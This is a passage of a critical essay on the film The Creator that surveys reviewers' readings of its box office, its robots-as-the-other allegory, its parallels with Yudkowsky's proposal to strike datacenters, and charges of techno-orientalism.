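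The experiment is also hard to reconcile with Edwards's support for consent and compensation. He said he had played the track to Zimmer, who found it amusing, but he did not mention asking Zimmer first. Zimmer still got the job, but a director with less money might settle for a 7-out-of-10 AI track instead of hiring a less famous composer. Edwards advised creative workers to learn to use AI as artists had learned to use Photoshop. He thought AI lacked taste, which would leave a role for people.

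### Whether the timing hurt the film

*The Creator* opened to $14.1 million in the United States and Canada, below a forecast of $16 million to $19 million, and finished with $104.3 million worldwide on an $80 million budget. It still almost certainly lost money at the box office, because cinemas keep a share of each ticket and the studio pays for marketing. When the total stood at $79 million, ComicBookMovie's *THE CREATOR Has Grossed Just $79M Worldwide* (2023) estimated that the film needed almost double that to cover its costs.

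Commentators disagreed about whether the AI debates contributed to the film's weak box office. Before it opened, The A.V. Club's *The Creator is next-level sci-fi* attributed the low forecasts to trailers that made the film look generic, the lack of a franchise or famous names, weak promotion, and a release in the middle of public arguments about generative AI. Ben Sherlock of Screen Rant thought those arguments helped the film, and blamed its Rotten Tomatoes score and ticket prices instead. Looper listed mixed feelings about AI as one reason, along with the absence of big stars, the actors' strike and confusing marketing.

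Others attributed the film's box office result to factors other than AI. WSLS's *'PAW Patrol' shows bark at box office* (2023) reported that horror and animated franchises had worked that weekend, while original films and comedies had not. /Film's *The Creator's Box Office Failure Says A Lot* pointed to heavy competition and the difficulty of selling science fiction on that scale without an established property.

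Nobody can separate these causes using one film's takings, because they all applied at once. The actors' strike is the hardest to isolate because it both kept AI in the news and kept the cast from promoting the film. Even proof that the strike reduced the film's takings would not show whether people stayed away because they disliked AI or because they had barely heard of *The Creator*. The missed forecast doesn't help either, since the forecasters already knew about the strikes and the public mood.

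People who bought tickets mostly liked the film. They gave it a B+ in CinemaScore's survey, and 81% were positive in PostTrak's. This is hard to reconcile with Edwards's picture of viewers sitting with their arms crossed, but anyone who hated the idea of the film would have stayed home and not been surveyed.

The Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and about half still were in the following years. But people who were afraid of sharks still went to see *Jaws*, and these figures do not show whether concern about AI would keep anyone away from a film.

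A year after *The Creator*, audiences were still willing to pay to see a kind robot. *The Wild Robot*, about a shipwrecked robot who raises an orphan gosling, opened to $35 million in the United States and Canada in September 2024, according to ABC News' *'Megalopolis' flops, 'The Wild Robot' soars at box office*. But it was a family animation with rave reviews and a bestselling book behind it, advantages that *The Creator* lacked, so the AI debates may still have hurt Edwards's film.

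## Humans as the aggressors

Edwards told the Los Angeles Times that he began with AI as the villain because it was the obvious starting point, but that the story flipped once he looked at it from the machines' side. He said people were trying to enslave AI and use it as a servant with no rights, "so we're clearly the baddie".

The comparison of robots to slaves assumes that a machine has a point of view, which a dishwasher, also a servant with no rights, does not. The argument also fits the film's war badly, because the Americans gave up their robot servants after Los Angeles and now want to destroy every robot. Slavery would explain why machines might rebel, which is the story Edwards had turned away from. In the same interview he said he was "100% sure" that people would treat sentient machines as equals, an odd prediction given that half the world tries to exterminate them in his film.

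Few critics defended the film's Americans, but critics disagreed about whether the machines stood for real AI, whether the war was at all justified, and whether Edwards was accusing humanity or only the United States.

### Whether the film is about AI at all

Vulture's *The Creator Is a Shockingly Good Sci-Fi Riff on Vietnam War Movies* (2023) calls the AI framing "just bait". Its critic based this on an early scene in which Joshua is clearing radioactive waste from the crater in Los Angeles. A colleague tells him that AIs bombed the city to take people's jobs, a claim she got from an online video. The critic thought this sounded like scaremongering about immigrants and not much like the arguments about ChatGPT at the time.

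On this reading, the film is about the people exterminating the AIs and how they justify it to themselves. Joshua, the main example, befriended AI rebels and fell in love with Maya while intending to betray them all, and this did not trouble him. Five years later he regrets losing her but has not rethought the war. When a robot seems upset, the American characters usually say its feelings are only programming. Alphie, a machine shaped like a six-year-old, tests this claim, because if it is true, destroying Alphie should be no harder than destroying any other machine.

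Lindsey Bahr of the Associated Press also thought the film's AI was "more allegory for the other" than the AI in the news. Bahr grouped it with the artificial people of *Blade Runner* and *Ex Machina*, whose sentience audiences have debated for years. In *The Creator (2023)*, kalafudra (2026) said more specifically that the machines stand for race, because the West blames all AI for what one AI did, as bigots blame a whole minority for one member's crime. kalafudra also thought the most interesting thing in the film was that white superiors manipulate a Black soldier into fighting this war, and complained that Edwards loses sight of it.

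The allegorical reading matches what Edwards said he intended, and it explains why he shows so little interest in how his machines work. Tomris Laffly, reviewing the film for TheWrap, accepted that it made sense as a story about fear of outsiders. But Laffly thought Edwards had "miscalculated what making 'other' robots would mean", because by 2023 people all over the world had legitimate and urgent fears about AI.

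This is a serious problem for the allegory, because stories about prejudice usually depend on the prejudice being groundless. If the feared group might really destroy a city, the story stops working, and it can make a reasonable worry about technology look like bigotry or make bigotry look reasonable. Edwards presumably wanted neither. The problem was much smaller when he started writing in 2018, since few people then had a practical reason to fear AI and he could use it much as other directors use aliens. Emmet Asher-Perrin made the same point about timing in the science fiction magazine Reactor, writing that "reality has caught up to us" and that studios now wanted to use the technology to take creative work from people.

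Laffly cited *Terminator 2* as a film that handled this better, writing that it showed the dangers of treating AI as human. It is a strange example, because in the same film a boy befriends a killer robot and audiences cry when it dies. However, the robot asks to be destroyed so that nobody can use its parts to build Skynet.

Laffly's objection leaves much of Vulture's reading intact, because it is mainly about the victims, while Vulture's critic was mainly describing the killers. People can talk themselves into cruelty in the same way whether or not their victims are dangerous, so a film can be perceptive about killers even if it has chosen the wrong stand-in for their victims.

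### Who destroyed Los Angeles

If the film is about how people justify a war, it matters whether they are right, but reviewers gave very different accounts of the event that started the war. Bahr and Chang both wrote that the machines set off the bomb. The Bulwark's critic called the bombing a "sneak attack by an AI-powered weapon". Hoai-Tran Bui, in *The Creator Is a Half-Baked Attempt at Sci-Fi Originality*, gave a motive, writing that the simulants revolted after decades of being treated as lesser beings.

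Other critics did not state as fact that AI carried out the bombing. Walter Chaw, in *The Creator (2023)*, wrote that AI "is accused of" it, and /Film described an attack "supposedly perpetrated by AI". The Reader's critic wrote that the humans blame the machines, while the machines blame a line of code that humans wrote. Ryan Bordow, writing for AZ Big Media, said flatly that AI had nothing to do with it.

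Some of this is probably caution about spoilers, since the film opens with the official story and Harun contradicts it much later. Bordow warned readers to skip the paragraph that discusses it. But Bordow's version goes further than the film does, because the film's only source for it is Harun. The Objective Standard's critic pointed out that Joshua never questions or investigates what Harun tells him. The film never refutes Harun's account either, and after two hours of gentle robots and brutal soldiers most viewers will want to believe him, though their sympathy isn't evidence about the bomb.

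Geeks of Color made the more defensible claim that the war rests on "questionable information", as the reviewer thought the wars in Vietnam and Iraq had. This could be true even if Harun is lying. A government that cannot show who destroyed its city has a poor case for bombing another country, even if its suspicion is correct.

If an AI did choose to destroy Los Angeles, the ban would be easy to defend, since nobody would want more of these machines until they knew why one had killed nearly a million people. The war would be much harder to defend. The Objective Standard's critic reasoned that a machine able to think and choose for itself can be guilty, so the Americans could pursue the attackers and their accomplices. But such a machine would also have rights, and the Americans would have to distinguish the guilty from innocent machines living in the same large country, because killing all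 of them would be genocide.

The same critic argued that if the machines were only following their programming, the Americans should be hunting the programmers. This is less convincing, since a faulty machine can be dangerous without being guilty. Banning the machines, and even destroying them if they feel nothing, could still make sense, but bombing villages full of people to reach them would not.

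So the war looks wrong on either account. In her review for Physics World, Kyla Rushman read the film as an argument against using a single act of violence as an excuse for genocide. That argument works whoever was responsible, so the film did not need Harun's revelation. Bordow thought the revelation made the film worse in every way, because it turned the AIs into "blameless, feeling machines" and made the oppressed "inhumanly innocent". It would have been braver to have an AI destroy Los Angeles on purpose and still ask the audience to oppose exterminating the rest.

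Software is often copied and people are not, which complicates this argument as well as kalafudra's comparison with race. It is unjust to suspect a whole people because of one murderer, but a fault in one machine may be present in every machine with the same design. Regulators grounded every Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes for this reason, and this was not generally seen as prejudice. The Americans would badly need to know whether New Asia's machines share a design in this way, but the film barely explores the question.

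### Bombing the data centres

The economist Tyler Cowen took the film as a comment on a real proposal. In Marginal Revolution's *The Creator (movie review with spoilers)*, he wrote that America was on a "misguided quest to bomb the proverbial data centers". He said the bad guys were "Eliezer and the Americans", and was surprised that Hollywood had cast them that way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist who had spent some twenty years warning about smarter-than-human AI. On 29 March 2023 he published an essay in TIME explaining that he had not signed the letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for far too little. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like the conditions at the time.

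He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down the large computer clusters used to train the most powerful systems, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as methods became more efficient. They would also track all sales of GPUs, the chips needed for this training. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They should also accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs.

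VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported this as a call to threaten to "nuke countries" that would not stop. Yudkowsky rejected that reading in a note he added two days after the essay came out. He meant conventional strikes, which risked nuclear retaliation by the country they hit, and he opposed using nuclear weapons first. He admitted that attacking a country for breaking an agreement it had never signed would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

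The film does resemble Yudkowsky's proposal. New Asia has refused to join a ban, and a coalition that fears extinction attacks it from the air. WORLD's radio review played a line from the film, "Execute her, or we go extinct." Yudkowsky wrote that countries should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, a view the film's American generals would share.

But Yudkowsky wanted to target data centers to stop people from building a dangerous AI, while the film's Americans are killing machines that already exist, along with the humans who live beside them. He also shared some of Edwards's concern for the machines. He wrote that people might create conscious digital minds by accident and that such minds "ought to have rights and shouldn't be owned", and he gave this as another reason to stop.

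The film's machines also differ from the AI Yudkowsky feared. He compared a fight against superhuman AI to the 11th century fighting the 21st, and thought humanity would lose completely. New Asia's machines lose battles to men with rifles. If they were what he feared, they would soon have destroyed NOMAD, so the Americans' winning is good evidence that they have attacked the wrong thing. Cowen can fairly call the film's war misguided, but only because Edwards made his machines both kind and weak. The film is not evidence about whether Yudkowsky was right about real ones.

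The possibility of error makes the film more awkward for Yudkowsky. Anyone who strikes first has to be confident that the target is dangerous, and the Americans may have fought for fifteen years over a bug. He briefly considered a case in which the data centre was harmless, but only to say that the allies should still announce in advance how they would act on their beliefs. He would presumably answer that a mistaken airstrike is a much smaller disaster than extinction. That is true, but the people of New Asia could reply that a government that reasons this way will be very hard to stop once it has the wrong target.

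### Humanity or America

Yudkowsky also insisted that nobody should treat the issue as a conflict between nations, but *The Creator* presents it almost entirely as one. Edwards said "we" were the villains, but almost all the killers in the film are American, and many humans side with the machines and die with them.

Collin Garbarino, reviewing the film for the Christian magazine WORLD, concluded that it was not really about AI, "because the U.S. military is the real villain". He saw it as condemning both the attempt to contain communism in Vietnam and the war on terror, and found it "a little tasteless" to imply that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were America's own fault. That complaint holds only if Harun's story is true, although in Garbarino's own summary AI sets off the bomb. The film also allows a milder parallel, in which the United States invaded the wrong country after 2001 but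 was not to blame for the attacks.

The soldiers behave badly. The Objective Standard's critic described one threatening to shoot a girl's dog for information he could have got by looking around, and another cutting off a dead scientist's face to get through a facial scanner. But theories of just war usually judge the reasons for going to war separately from the way an army fights it, so soldiers can commit atrocities in a war their country was right to fight. Edwards makes the Americans so nasty that viewers may not notice how little he does to answer the case for the war.

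This is also a problem for Vulture's reading. People who justify terrible acts to themselves are interesting because they are not monsters. In the French review *THE CREATOR 2023*, Demangeon (2026) complained that Colonel Howell is a one-dimensional military brute. Engadget's critic thought the film had little to say because it makes American aggression "undoubtedly evil" and the machines' cause inherently good. Joshua, who changes his mind, supports Vulture's case much better than the people giving him orders do.

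Asher-Perrin found the politics incoherent because the film doesn't explain how New Asia has defied the West over AI for so long if it cannot protect its citizens from an orbital weapon, or why it doesn't protect them if it can. A real war between major powers would probably turn nuclear, and the West is not the only side with weapons. Africa and South America play no part in the story. The film suggests near the end that people around the world are protesting against NOMAD, but no character ever meets them.

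This matters because the film's moral argument depends heavily on New Asia's helplessness. If New Asia had its own missiles and a superior AI, it would be a rival, and Americans would have some reason to fear it. It could also hit back, which was the danger that Yudkowsky had to spend a whole addendum on. Edwards's Americans can bomb for years without anyone threatening their cities in return, so the audience never has to wonder whether they are anything but bullies. Fistful of Wits' *The Creator (2023)* (2026) more or less recommends dismissing such criticism as nitpicking. It praises the conflict with a "fearful and hardhearted imperialist anti-AI America" but considers the film best seen "emotions-first", because following the logic is a good way to get stuck.

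### Vietnam and techno-orientalism

Nearly every critic noticed the parallels with the Vietnam War. Vulture's critic pointed to hovercraft gliding over rice plants and American troops holding weeping villagers at gunpoint, and thought the film was an effective attack on American imperialism. Chang found the same images "queasy and heavy-handed". Bui liked the idea of a blockbuster about the bloody legacy of American power but thought Edwards did not understand how disturbing the images were. She also grew tired of watching soldiers mow down "Vietnamese-looking farmers and children". Sara Merican, in the BFI's magazine Sight and Sound, thought some viewers would find the bombing especially tone-deaf because Edwards had shot the film in Vietnam and Thailand.

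Critics disagreed most sharply over techno-orientalism, the habit in Western fiction of equating Asia and Asian people with advanced or inhuman technology. Confluence, a New York University publication, links this habit to American fears of Japan's growing dominance in electronics, and says such films portray Asians as both too backward and dangerously far ahead.

Vulture's critic saw New Asia as a "rebuke" to this tradition. *Blade Runner* filled its Los Angeles with Asian signs and styles but few Asian residents, whereas Edwards went to Asia and filmed a crowded, multilingual country. Chang thought *The Creator* was the latest example of the tradition because it "reflexively equates Asians with advanced technology". Merican also found this techno-futuristic Asia familiar, and objected that its people have little agency and are mainly collateral damage in an American spectacle.

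Both sides are partly right. Edwards did include Asian people, and he removed the menace, since his New Asia threatens nobody who leaves it alone. But he still equated Asians with machines, and he kept both images that Confluence describes by placing farmers in paddy fields alongside the most advanced robots in the world. Chaw thought the film's admiration was part of the problem. He argued that *Blade Runner* at least reflected an American fear of Japanese corporations, while *The Creator* presents Asians as "robots and robot-lovers" whom Americans must learn to see as human.

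Several critics also objected to the country itself. Asher-Perrin called it racist to suppose that so many peoples would cheerfully merge into one state, and noted that the film doesn't specify where any of its Asian characters come from. Siddhant Adlakha of Joy Sauce, whom The Reader quotes, noticed that the rebels live in Hindu temples and wave triangular orange flags, which are symbols of India's Hindu nationalist right. That makes the flag a very poor emblem for a persecuted minority, and Edwards probably didn't know what it stood for.

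Edwards could have fixed the flags with a little research, but the film's equation of Asians with robots is harder to fix because the allegory depends on it. If the machines stand for the victims of American wars in Asia, the film has to make viewers see Asians when they look at robots. The Mary Sue called the result "a conflation of robots with Asians and Asians with robots", and Bui thought it ruined what could have been a bold idea.

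Laffly objected that robots are a poor stand-in for a persecuted people because there are good reasons to fear AI. Bui's objection is worse for the film, because a Vietnamese villager can certainly feel, while whether a machine can is an open question, and Edwards himself treated it as one in interviews. Vulture's critic could reply that some American soldiers in Vietnam behaved as though they doubted that villagers could feel, and that the film is about people like them. But Joshua changes his mind because he sees the machines love, mourn and protect their children. Chaw summed up the film's big question as "What if robots were people?" and then asked, "What if Asians were people, too?"
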